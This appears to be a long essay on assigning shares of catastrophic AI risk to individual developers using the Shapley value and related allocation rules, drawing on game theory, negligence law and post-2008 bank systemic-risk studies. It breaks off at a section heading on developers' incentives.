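Guillermo Owen proposed a rule in 1977 that keeps efficiency but takes account of which players belong together. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) sets out the rule and its axioms. The rule first uses the Shapley value to divide the total among groups, treating each group as a single player. It then divides each group's charge among its members. The result is the same as averaging over only those orders in which each group's members arrive one after another.

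If A's two successors still belong to one corporate group, that group owes 4%, as A did before. Each successor owes 2%, while B and C owe 4% each. The group would owe 4% even if A had split into ten, because a group's total always equals its Shapley value in the game between groups.

The Owen value does not preserve symmetry between developers in different groups. One of A's successors owes half as much as B, though either of them would create a 12% risk alone. Owen's axioms require equal charges only for equivalent players in the same group and for equivalent groups.

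The Owen value does not solve the problem of mergers. If A and B come under one parent company, their joint charge still falls from 8% to 6%:

| Rule | A's charge before and after it splits | Joint charge of A and B before and after they merge | Do the charges sum to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4%, then 6% | 8%, then 6% | Always |
| Banzhaf | 3%, then 3% | 6%, then 6% | Not in general |
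| Owen, with subsidiaries grouped | 4%, then 4% | 8%, then 6% | Always |

A regulator could keep the joint charge at 8% by treating A and B as separate groups after the merger. This would work for a while, but after several years of shared staff and models, nobody could tell which part of the company had been A.

### Who counts as one developer

All these rules need a list of players, which sellers in a data market may try to manipulate. Burnat and Davidson propose calculating the shares for clusters of data that appear to have the same source, whatever names the sellers have given. In their tests with synthetic data, copying multiplied a seller's payment by 1.74 under the ordinary Shapley value but by 0.96 with clusters. Comparing the data can expose copies, but detecting a seller who divides a dataset into parts that have nothing in common requires other evidence, such as links between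 accounts or identity checks. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call such splitting a "shell company attack" and propose a value for groups that resists it.

An AI regulator should be able to prevent false identities more easily than a data market can. Burnat and Davidson cite an older argument that this requires a trusted authority or a scarce resource. A regulator is an authority that can demand ownership records, and large training runs need scarce chips. The regulator could treat companies as one developer if the same parent can order all of them to stop. Partly owned companies would still be hard to classify, as would a laboratory that depends on one investor for computing power.

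If the regulator charges subsidiaries separately, their parent may try to move risky projects between them. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* proves that such a move cannot change their combined charge under the Shapley value if it leaves unchanged both the subsidiaries' joint risk and the risk that each outside developer adds to any coalition. If the move changes what outside developers add, the combined charge can change. Among rules that satisfy efficiency and symmetry, only an equal split keeps the combined charge fixed in that case too.

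Ownership is less helpful when one organisation builds on another's model. Suppose A publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run and alter it. The model is safe as published, but there is a 12% risk of catastrophe once anybody fine-tunes it, which means training it further, in a way that removes its safeguards. One fine-tuner is enough, and more add nothing. A's charge then depends on how the regulator counts them:

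| How the regulator counts the fine-tuners | A's charge | Fine-tuners' charges, summed |
|---|---|---|
| As one player | 6% | 6% |
| As two players | 8% | 4% |
| As 99 players | 11.88% | 0.12% |
| As part of the background | 12% | 0% |

A would prefer the first row, but that row is hard to defend if the fine-tuners are strangers and nobody has the authority to stop them all. Counting them separately makes A responsible for nearly all of the risk, because at least one fine-tuner arrives before A in almost every order.

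The choice matters even more if the model is dangerous as published. Suppose 99 other organisations download the weights and run them unchanged. If the regulator treats them as perfect substitutes for A, the 12% is split equally among 100 developers, and A has reduced its charge to 0.12% by giving its model away. But if the downloaded copies could not have existed without A, the other 99 organisations add no risk to any group, and A owes the full 12%.

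## What it means for a developer to be absent

A's share for publishing its model was either 0.12% or 12%, depending on whether the downloaded copies would exist in a world without A. A similar question arises for every coalition risk v(S), because v(S) describes a world in which some developers are absent, and a developer can be absent in more than one way.

Developer A might never have existed, in which case its rivals would lack any methods it published and might be years behind where they are now. Alternatively, A might shut down today, and its rivals would keep everything they had learned from it. Or A might stay in business but take the precautions of a careful developer, which lawyers call due care.

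Suppose A invented methods that B now uses, and the total risk is 20%. These invented figures show how the charges could differ:

| What "absent" means | Both absent | Only B absent | Only A absent | Neither absent | A's Shapley charge | B's Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed | 0% | 12% | 4% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Leaves today | 0% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Takes due care | 5% | 14% | 12% | 20% | 8.5% | 6.5% |

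The "never existed" row shows how much of today's risk is due to each developer's having been founded. A's charge is highest here because B would be far less dangerous without A's methods. The "leaves today" row covers exit and would interest a regulator considering closing one of the companies. The "due care" row covers negligence. Its charges sum to only 15% because they exclude the 5% that would remain even if both developers were careful. A regulator using this row for a risk budget would have to subtract that 5% before setting ceilings, as with the background risk.

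### Building due care into the coalition risks

Lando and Schweizer use the due-care meaning. They define due care as the acts with the least social cost, counting both the harm and the cost of precautions. For any group S, they take the harm when the members of S act as they actually did and everyone else takes due care, and subtract the harm when everyone takes due care.

One of their examples has two polluting firms. Due care allows each to emit 10 units, but A emits 15 and B emits 25. The harm is the square of total emissions:

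| | B emits 25 | B emits 10 (due care) | B emits 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A emits 15 | 1,600 | 625 | 225 |
| A emits 10 (due care) | 1,225 | 400 | 100 |
| A emits 0 | 625 | 100 | 0 |

If an absent firm is one that takes due care, A alone adds 625 − 400 = 225, B alone adds 1,225 − 400 = 825, and together they add 1,200. The Shapley charges are then 300 for A and 900 for B. If an absent firm is one that emits nothing, the charges are 600 for A and 1,000 for B. The first pair of charges is proportional to what each firm emitted above its limit (5 and 15 units), and the second to everything it emitted (15 and 25 units).

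Whether someone owes anything can also depend on which of the two meanings is used. Lando and Schweizer borrow the example of a cricket ground that should have a ten-foot wall but has a nine-foot one. If a ball flies over at more than ten feet and hits somebody, the owner's negligence made no difference, but there would have been no accident without the cricket. A developer would be in the same position if it omitted a recommended safeguard that the attacker could have got past anyway.

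Most legal scholars agree that courts ask what would have happened without the negligence, not without the whole activity. But Lando and Schweizer point out that a court may use the whole activity when it can't tell what due care would have achieved. In the pollution example, doing so would double A's Shapley charge. The risk of this is greater for AI, because nobody has agreed on a standard of due care for advanced systems or measured what would happen if everyone met it.

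Lando and Schweizer leave open what to do when one party acts before another. They note that at some point an earlier act becomes part of the state of nature that later parties must take into account. If AI developer A's published methods are now part of that state of nature, A's absence means that A leaves today, and B should answer for the 10% risk it can create with those methods. If the methods still count as A's doing, A's absence means that A never existed, and B should answer only for the 4% it could have created without them.

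### What the remaining developers would do

Even after we settle how B came to be absent, we still have to decide what A does next. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it. Those choices may depend on who else is building it.

Take the "leaves today" row again. Both developers together create a 20% risk. If A went on exactly as before without B, it would create 12%, and B would create 10% without A. The charges are 11% for A and 9% for B. But suppose A is hurrying only because of B, and would slow down and create just 4% if it had no rival. When A arrives first it now adds 4 points instead of 12, and B, arriving second, adds 16 instead of 8:

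| A's conduct without B | A alone | B alone | Both | A's charge | B's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12% | 10% | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Slows down | 4% | 10% | 20% | 7% | 13% |

The two rows describe the same actual world, with the same models running under the same safeguards. Four percentage points move from A to B only because the rows differ in what A would do in a hypothetical world.

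With two developers, A's charge is half of v(N) + v({A}) − v({B}), so the stand-alone risks affect it only through their difference. If B would also slow down, cutting its stand-alone risk by eight points to 2%, the charges go back to 11% and 9%. Each developer therefore has a reason to insist that it would be careful if its rival were absent, and to doubt the same claim from its rival.

Such claims are hard to check, but there is some evidence. In the announcement that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are so close together. This suggests that Anthropic would wait longer without close rivals, but it doesn't show how much longer or how much safer its models would be. Lifland would explicitly tie the pace of American development to its rivals, resuming as slowly as possible without losing if China refused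 a deal and seemed determined to race.

### A contest in which safety depends on the field

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, works out how far competitors would relax their safeguards. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past some unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and a developer whose technology has strength xᵢ wins with probability xᵢ^α / Σ xⱼ^α. A small lead in strength raises this probability more when α is larger.

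A developer that is more careful than a rival can raise its chance of winning, without adding any risk, by loosening its restrictions to the rival's level. So in equilibrium, when no developer can gain by changing its own choice, they all choose the same restrictions. How loose these are depends only on the developer that most wants to win, since it has the strongest motive to loosen them further.

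In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in proportion to strength. With n developers, the risk in the safest equilibrium is

p = 1 / [1 + (n² / (n − 1)) × (1 + π/n) / (απ)],

where π is the value of winning to the most eager developer, measured against a catastrophe that counts as a loss of 1. (Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too.) With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives:

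| Developers active | Risk | Added by the last to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 6.67% | 6.67 points |
| 3 | 6.06% | −0.61 points |
| 4 | 5.20% | −0.86 points |

A lone developer wins whatever it does, so it takes no risk. Risk is highest with two developers, because as more join, a slight lead becomes less likely to beat all the others, while dying in a catastrophe stays just as bad for each developer.

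With three identical developers, each has a but-for charge of −0.61% and a Shapley charge of 2.02%. Each could truthfully say that its presence makes the world safer, but the risk would disappear if any two of them left.

These coalition risks assume that the remaining developers adjust their restrictions when another is absent. If they kept the restrictions they chose in the three-way race, any one of them would create the full 6.06% alone, because the loosest restrictions determine the risk and all three have the same ones. Identical developers are each assigned 2.02% under either assumption, but the choice of assumption affects their shares if they differ in how much they want to win.

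Suppose winning is worth 0.1 to A but only 0.02 to B and to C. A race between B and C alone would create a 1.46% risk, while any race that included A would be as dangerous as before. With adjusted conduct, the Shapley value assigns 3.75% to A and 1.15% each to B and C. With fixed conduct, it assigns 2.02% to each company. All three companies have the same safeguards, so the case for assigning A about three times as much risk as B or C rests entirely on how B and C would behave without it.

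I would not read much into the exact numbers. If α were 30 instead of 3, the risk with two developers would be about 42%, and nobody knows what α is for AI. The risk with a lone developer is zero because the model assumes that some level of the technology is perfectly safe and that the only drawback of restrictions is lost strength. The finding that a third developer lowers the risk also depends on all developers sharing a single threshold. If each developer could cause its own accidents, a third might well raise the risk.

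### Users, staff and money that move

Developers also leave behind customers, staff and computing power, which may move to the companies that remain. Suppose A and B each have half of all users, and the risk comes from accidents in use. A's product is three times as dangerous per user, so A accounts for 7.5 percentage points of a 10% total risk and B for 2.5. If a company's users gave up AI when it closed, the two companies' risks would add, and the Shapley value would assign 7.5 points to A and 2.5 to B.

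If the users switched to the other company instead, A alone would create 15% and B alone 5%. A's charge would be (15 + 5)/2 = 10%, and B's would be (5 − 5)/2 = 0%. B's customers still have accidents, but B's presence keeps them from using A's more dangerous product.

McQuillin and Sugden (2018), in *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, distinguish a player who leaves and takes its resources with it from one who leaves and hands them to someone else. In their example, one player has a right-hand glove, two others each have a left-hand glove, and only a pair is worth anything. This has the same structure as the case of the AI leader with a dangerous method and two followers with the computing power to use it, where the total risk was 12%.

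Suppose one follower closes. If its chips are scrapped or the other follower buys them, the leader and the surviving follower can create the 12% risk only together, so each is assigned 6 percentage points. If the leader buys the chips, it can create the whole 12% alone, so the surviving follower becomes a null player and is assigned nothing. The total risk stays at 12% in all three cases, but the surviving follower's share depends on what happens to the chips.

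### Games with externalities

An ordinary coalition risk, v(S), doesn't account for what the developers outside S are doing. In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced games in partition function form, which do. A partition sorts all the players into separate groups, and the game gives each group a value that can change with how the others are sorted. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) calls the externality positive if a group benefits when outsiders merge and negative if the group is worse off.

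In these games, outsiders are usually still in business. Casajus and colleagues show how much this matters with four identical firms selling the same product. If the firms form k cartels, each cartel's profit is proportional to 1/(k + 1)². If firm 4 had never existed, the other three could form a monopoly and earn 1/4 in these units. If we only remove firm 4 from the list of players, it goes on selling, and a cartel of the other three earns 1/9. Casajus and colleagues say that a removed player "casts a shadow" on the remaining game.

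For AI, the outsiders might be developers that take due care, either separately or together. Suppose there is no risk if A, B and C are all careful, a 3% risk if one is careless, 12% if two are and 18% if all three are. But if B and C are careful and pool their research, A rushes to avoid being overtaken and creates a 9% risk instead of 3%. A's stand-alone charge is therefore 3% if B and C work separately and 9% if they work together.

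Most extensions of the Shapley value deal with this in two steps. They first choose or average over the outsiders' arrangements to get a single number for each group, and then apply the ordinary formula. Of the five extensions compared in *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (2019), only Roger Myerson's, from 1977, does not work this way. In the example, three of the available choices give:

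| Assumption about outsiders | A's charge | B's charge | C's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stays separate | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Both arrangements are equally likely | 7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| They form one bloc | 8% | 5% | 5% |

*Steady Marginality* (2011) describes the first and last rows as the two extremes, one free of externalities and the other absorbing all of them. There are also several ways to average. Three outsiders can be arranged in five ways, and one rule gives each arrangement a weight of 1/5. Another gives 1/3 to the arrangement in which all three form a single bloc and 1/6 to each of the other four. In *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017) trace this second rule to their own earlier work.

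The extensions disagree because Shapley's axioms refer to what a player adds to a group, and with externalities this amount depends on where the player goes when it leaves. It might stand alone or join any of the other groups, each with a different effect. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) proves that the four axioms again allow only one value once we define a marginal contribution, but the axioms do not supply that definition.

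The choice can produce strange results. McQuillin (2008), in *The extended and generalized Shapley value*, considers three players who together earn 1 if they all cooperate and nothing otherwise, except that player b loses 1 if no two of them cooperate. Myerson's rule gives b two thirds of the gain, although b differs from the others only in having a weaker position. Keeping outsiders separate gives b nothing, and the average in Macho-Stadler and colleagues' rule gives b a sixth. McQuillin's own rule, which puts all outsiders in one bloc, gives b a third.

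McQuillin argues that his rule is the only acceptable one, because applying a solution to its own results should leave them unchanged. Casajus and colleagues argue for the average that Macho-Stadler and colleagues favour, because it preserves balanced contributions, the property that any two players affect each other's shares equally. Each rule is unique only if one accepts the property behind it. A regulator cannot use either property to predict what B and C would do if they stopped being careless. The theory is also usually used to divide what the players would obtain as a single group, whereas a regulator wants to divide the risk from developers who are competing.

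### Whether one meaning is correct

v(S) is defined as the risk if only the developers in S are active, which doesn't determine A's stand-alone risk unless we also specify why B is absent. If A would slow down without B, its stand-alone risk is 4%, not 12%, but what A would do depends on the reason for B's absence. If B went bankrupt, A might buy its chips and hire its staff. If a regulator closed B for carelessness, A would probably tighten its own safeguards to avoid being closed too.

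What it means for a developer to be absent depends on what the charge is for. A regulator deciding whether to close B needs to predict what would follow, including how A would respond and where B's users would go. A court dividing liability for negligence has reason to hold A's actual conduct fixed, as Lando and Schweizer do, because otherwise A could reduce its share by showing that it was careless only because it had a rival. Someone asking how the industry became so dangerous would want to know what B could have built if A had never existed.

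The meaning of absence is therefore a choice, but what would happen under a given meaning is a question of fact. If a regulator has decided to allow for A's response but is unsure whether A would slow down, it can average the charges for the two cases, as it can with rival risk models. With equal weights, the charges would be 9% for A and 11% for B. But if the regulator is unsure whether to measure history or negligence, an average would measure neither.

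The regulator should also decide what "absent" means before anyone calculates a charge, and apply the same meaning to every developer. In the example, A would prefer a rule that allows for its slowing down, under which it pays for 7%, and B would prefer one that holds conduct fixed, under which it pays for 9%. If each were charged under the rule it prefers, the charges would sum to 16%, and nobody would pay for the other four points of risk.

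## Computing the charge and estimating the coalition risks

Once a regulator has decided what it means for a developer to be absent, it needs to estimate the risk for every coalition and compute the charges from those risks. The computation is easy when there are only a handful of leading developers, but estimating the risks is very hard because all but one of the coalitions are hypothetical.

Five developers can form 31 non-empty coalitions, and ten can form 1,023. The thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 could form 8,191. Given each coalition's risk, a laptop could compute all thirteen charges in less than a second. Thirty developers could form more than a billion coalitions, which is too many to evaluate if estimating each risk requires a long simulation.

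An exact calculation generally needs every coalition risk, because each one has some weight in every developer's charge. Shortcuts exist only when the risks follow a pattern. For example, if thirty developers fall into three types of ten interchangeable developers each, a coalition's risk depends only on how many of each type it contains, which leaves 11 × 11 × 11 − 1 = 1,330 cases.

Even a simple pattern doesn't guarantee a quick calculation. Standke and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, study databases, where the players are stored facts and the total is the answer to a query. A computer can find the Shapley values quickly for some queries, but for others the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method for #P-hard problems stays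 fast in the worst case as the number of players grows. Which queries are hard depends on the kind of answer, and a query that is easy when it asks for a sum can be hard when it asks for an average. This need not worry a regulator with ten developers, because hardness in this sense is about how the computation grows as players are added.

### Sampling random orders

With many developers, a regulator can estimate a developer's charge instead of calculating it exactly. The regulator picks a random order in which the developers arrive, records how much risk that developer adds on arrival, and repeats this many times. The average of these amounts approaches the Shapley charge.

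Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how many orders are enough. Suppose no developer ever lowers the risk, so that the amount a developer adds is always between zero and the total risk. With m random orders, the chance that the estimate misses the true charge by more than a fraction ε of the total risk is then at most 2exp(−2mε²). For a 5% chance of missing by more than 1% of the total,

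m = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

About 18,400 random orders are therefore enough to estimate one developer's charge to within 1% of the total risk with 95% confidence, however many developers there are. If the total risk is 10%, the margin is 0.1 percentage points. Estimating the charges of ten developers so that all are within that margin with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 orders. If a developer could also lower the risk by as much as the total, the range of possible changes in risk would double, and a single charge would need about 74,000 orders.

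Sampling is pointless for a small industry. Each order requires two coalition risks, one with the developer and one without it, so 18,400 orders require up to 36,800. Fifteen developers have only 32,767 non-empty coalitions, so the regulator might as well use them all. In a very large industry, the 1% margin may be too wide, because with a hundred developers the average charge is also 1% of the total.

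Newer methods need fewer samples. Liu and colleagues describe estimators that first fit a simple approximation to the coalition values, chosen so that its Shapley values are easy to calculate, and then use sampling only to correct the approximation's error. Their method, EASE, uses a trial sample to choose the approximation and the coalitions to examine next. In their tests, it had smaller errors than earlier methods for the same number of evaluations.

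These methods were designed for machine learning, where finding the value of a coalition might mean retraining a model on part of its data. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but it gives an answer. A regulator cannot rerun the AI industry without one of its companies. Sampling reduces the number of hypothetical worlds to consider, but the regulator still has to judge the risk in each one.

### How errors reach the charges

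There is little evidence about the risk even in the actual world, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened. Ten years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a constant risk above about 26% a year. The models also change so quickly that the safety record of last year's models may be weak evidence about next year's.

Suppose a regulator overestimates the risk of every non-empty coalition by the same amount, c. In any order of arrival, only the first developer's contribution is too high, because each later contribution is the difference between two estimates that are both too high by c. With n developers, each comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each charge is too high by c/n. With ten developers and an error of five percentage points, every charge is half a percentage point too high.

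An error of c in the total risk alone has the same effect, because it changes only the contribution of the last developer to arrive. The total risk therefore does not affect the difference between two developers' charges. With two developers, for instance, A's charge minus B's is always v({A}) − v({B}), so a regulator could know the total risk exactly and still not know which developer should pay more.

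If every coalition risk is wrong by the same factor, every charge is wrong by that factor too, but each developer's share of the total is still correct. Someone who can't tell whether the total risk is 2% or 20% might still be able to say that A should bear 60% of it.

Independent errors are worse. One might expect a thousand of them to cancel out, but they don't, because a few coalitions have most of the influence. Three of the risks in developer i's charge have a weight of 1/n each: the total risk, the risk without i, and i's stand-alone risk. With ten developers, these three account for more than four fifths of the variance in the charge. If σ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the error in each coalition risk, adding up the squares of all the weights gives

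variance of a charge = (σ²/n²) × (2A − 1),

where A is the sum of 1/C(n − 1, k) for k from 0 to n − 1, and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k developers from n − 1. The table assumes a total risk of 10% and errors of one percentage point:

| Developers | Average charge | Error in each charge if all coalition risks are off by 1 point | Typical error in a charge if the errors are independent |
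|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.50 points | 0.87 points |
| 5 | 2% | 0.20 points | 0.42 points |
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 points | 0.19 points |
| 13 | 0.77% | 0.08 points | 0.14 points |

If the errors in the coalition risk estimates are independent and each is a tenth of the total risk, the resulting errors in the charges are roughly a fifth of the average charge. Adding developers does not reduce this fraction much.

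In the race between A and B, the charges were 11% and 9%. If the estimate of each coalition risk has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between the charges has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is larger than the two-point difference. There would then be about a one in four chance that B's correct charge is higher than A's.

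### How economists did it for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, economists used the Shapley value to work out how much each bank contributes to the risk of a banking crisis. Much of this work comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, applied the method to 20 large international institutions. They needed four numbers for each:

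- its size, measured by its liabilities
- its probability of default within a year
- the share of its liabilities that would be lost if it failed, which they assumed to be 55% for every institution
- how strongly its fortunes depended on a shock common to all of them.

The second and fourth come from estimates by Moody's KMV, a firm that infers such figures from the market prices of banks' shares and debt. In the model, an institution fails if the value of its assets falls too low, and that value depends partly on the common shock and partly on a shock of its own. A computer draws these shocks many times and records the losses. A group's risk is its average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes.

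This procedure computes more than a million coalition risks from a short list of inputs. This works because each institution's chance of failing in the model doesn't depend on which others are present, so removing an institution only removes its losses. The same shortcut would work for AI developers if their accidents were independent or shared a common cause, but not if they were racing.

The results were hard to predict from any one input. The largest institution contributed the most risk, but one of the smallest contributed the fourth most because it was comparatively likely to fail.

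Tarashev and colleagues cautioned that market prices tend to be most optimistic while a crisis is building up, and that some institutions have no share price. Bank supervisors have private information, but they had not developed tools for estimating how likely banks were to fail together. The article suggests that policymakers sort institutions into a few broad groups instead of relying on exact charges. For AI, this would avoid treating A as worse than B because of a two-point difference that could easily be an error.

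### Contribution and participation

Tarashev and colleagues (2010) compare two ways of dividing the same risk. The usual Shapley calculation measures each bank's contribution. The other method takes the crises of the actual system as given and measures how much of the loss in them comes from each bank, which the later literature calls the bank's participation.

One of their invented systems has five small banks, each with 7% of the system, and five large banks, each with 13%. The measure of risk is the loss the system has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. When the correlation between the values of two banks' assets is 36%, this loss is 14.3 cents per dollar, the loss from two large banks failing. When the correlation is 52%, it is 15.4 cents, the loss from four small banks failing.

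| Correlation | Small banks' share by contribution | Small banks' share by participation |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 34% | 0% |
| 52% | 28% | 100% |

Participation attributes none of the risk to the small banks in one case and all of it in the other. The contrast is so extreme partly because the calculation uses a single size of loss. Tarashev and colleagues recommend participation for setting fair premiums for insurance against a crisis, and contribution for rules meant to limit the risk.

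An AI regulator might find participation attractive because it requires no hypothetical coalitions, only an estimate of how much of the actual risk comes from each company's own models. It would also address a developer's complaint about being charged because a rival is in a hurry. If only B cuts corners in the race, participation charges A 6% and B 14%, instead of charging A 11% and B 9%.

The drawback is that a company would pay nothing for making others more dangerous. *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (Drehmann and Tarashev, 2011) describes an invented system of nine banks, one of which only passes loans between the other eight. That bank owes the public nothing, so the public loses nothing directly when it fails, and its participation is zero. But it links banks that would otherwise have no connection, so one bank's failure can bring down another. Its Shapley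 charge is 0.22% of the size of the system, out of a total risk of 4.85%. An AI company that published dangerous methods but whose own products were safe would be in a similar position.

### When the links between banks are unknown

Drehmann and Tarashev also studied 20 real banks, using balance sheets from the end of 2009. Their model includes loans between banks, so the chance that a bank fails now depends on which others are present. They therefore had to decide how the other banks' balance sheets change when one bank is absent. They assumed that the remaining banks replace their loans to it with a safe asset and borrow from outside the system whatever it had lent them.

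They drew a million sets of shocks, and for each of the roughly million groups of banks they worked out which failures would cause others. But they didn't know who had lent to whom. Banks publish their total lending to other banks but not the individual loans, so Drehmann and Tarashev tried two guesses that fit the totals. One spreads each bank's lending as evenly as possible, and the other concentrates it among a few borrowers. The table shows the total risk and the Shapley charges of two of the banks, as percentages of the size of the system:

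| Assumed links | Total risk | Bank C | Bank K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Spread evenly | 4.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Concentrated | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Even an exact estimate of the total risk would not be enough to determine the charges. Between the second and third rows, the total risk hardly changes, but K's charge rises by two thirds and C's by about a third. C's charge rises even though C becomes slightly less likely to be brought down by another bank, because C borrows heavily from other banks and its failure harms them more when lending is concentrated.

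### A threshold for a crisis

In the Bank of England paper *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, Garratt, Webber and Willison (2012) say that a crisis begins when the failed banks' share of the system's assets passes a threshold. The bank whose failure pushes that share past the threshold is responsible for the crisis. Each bank's charge is the proportion of possible shocks in which it is responsible for a crisis.

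In their main example, a shock reduces the value of domestic and foreign assets in some proportion, and that proportion determines the order in which the banks fail. Banks with little capital tend to fail early, as do those with many assets of the kind that is hardest hit. Some orders are therefore more likely than others, and some are impossible. The paper uses invented banks only:

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 |
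|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets per unit of capital | 4.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Charge if the threshold is half of all assets | 38% | 42% | 20% | – |
| Charge if the threshold is a fifth | 41% | 0% | 59% | – |
| Charge if the threshold is half and Bank 4 joins | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

With three banks and a threshold of half, the second failure always takes the total past the threshold, as with the car at the lookout. The ordinary Shapley value would charge each bank a third. Here Bank 2 has the largest charge because it is often the second to fail, even though it is the smallest bank and has the most capital for its size. If the threshold is a fifth, the first failure is enough, and Bank 2's charge is zero because it never fails first. When Bank 4 joins, its charge is zero, although it is the weakest bank, because it never takes the total past the threshold.

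Garratt and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem counter-intuitive. Their method considers only shocks large enough to cause a crisis and ignores how likely each bank is to fail. It would be an odd way to charge AI developers, since the most careful company might pay the most for being the last to have an accident. The example also shows how much the result depends on the threshold, and nobody knows how much dangerous capability or how many failures it would take to cause an AI catastrophe.

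### What AI developers lack

The banking studies had to guess at some of their inputs, but a regulator of AI would have to guess at nearly all of them:

| Input | Source for banks | Difficulty for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Balance sheets | Users, computing power and capability could each give a different ranking |
| Risk from one company alone | Prices of shares and debt | Investors would bear little of the harm, so prices don't reflect it |
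| Loss if it fails | An assumed percentage | There are no past catastrophes to compare |
| Tendency to fail together | Correlations in market prices | Models may share flaws that nobody has found |
| Effect on one another | Total lending between banks | Copying and racing don't appear on a balance sheet |

Drehmann and Tarashev assumed that bankruptcy destroys 20% of what a bank's creditors are owed, and they could at least compare that figure with a study of failed American banks. Ziosi and colleagues note that other industries have a large literature on analysing hazards, but that its application to the most advanced AI is still limited. They also find little stable scientific agreement, because the technology changes so fast.

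A regulator could make fewer guesses by using the pieces from the proof of Shapley's theorem. It would estimate one piece for each developer alone and one for each pair, and assume that larger groups have no further effect. Each developer's charge is then its own piece plus half the piece for each pair it belongs to. For ten developers, this takes 55 guesses instead of 1,023.

The method works well for small, independent risks. In the example with risks of 10%, 10% and 2%, leaving out the piece for all three developers changes the total by 0.02 percentage points. But the method fails when developers are substitutes. If any one of three developers would create the same 10% risk, the pieces for single developers add up to 30 percentage points and the pieces for pairs subtract 30, so the method puts the total risk at zero instead of 10%. A regulator would do better to build a separate model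 for each kind of hazard, as the bank economists did for defaults.

### Estimates of one company's effect

None of the works discussed so far calculates Shapley charges for named AI developers. Researchers have calculated Shapley values for simulated AI agents, which they can remove before rerunning the simulation. The closest thing for real companies is a set of forecasts of what would happen if they slowed down.

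Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, until at least January. Lifland thinks his model's estimate of the delay's effect, two to three days, is slightly too low. He also considers waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry.

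Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, study the same proposals. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The figures for superintelligence in the table are theirs, and the rest are Lifland's:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
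|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

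The two sets of figures are broadly consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the original version of the model had "huge weaknesses". That version based its forecasts on the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete, and it was unclear how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers. Lifland et al. have since added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

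These forecasts are in days, whereas a coalition risk is a probability. To convert days into risk, we would need to know how much each extra day of delay lowers the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would lower the total risk from 20% to 15%, and that shorter delays would help in proportion. A delay of two and a half days would then lower it by about 0.03 percentage points. Amodei has argued, in a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", but this is too imprecise to use in the formula.

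Rivals might also respond when a company slows down. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one company stops training more capable models, moves staff to safety research and products, and starts again if the others don't follow. Suppose the total risk is 20%, and that such a pause would lower it to 5% if rivals followed and to 19% if they didn't. If the chance that they follow is 10%, the expected risk is 17.6%, a reduction of 2.4 points. More than half of that reduction comes from the possibility that rivals follow. If the chance were 20%, the reduction would be 3.8 points, so a modest disagreement about how rivals would respond can change the estimated reduction by more than half.

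Even a reliable forecast of this kind would supply only one of the numbers needed to compute a Shapley charge. It compares the actual world with one in which a single company does less, so at best it estimates that company's but-for charge. The company's stand-alone charge has the same weight in the formula, and estimating it would require working out how dangerous the company would be if it had no rivals.

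## What the charge would lead developers to do

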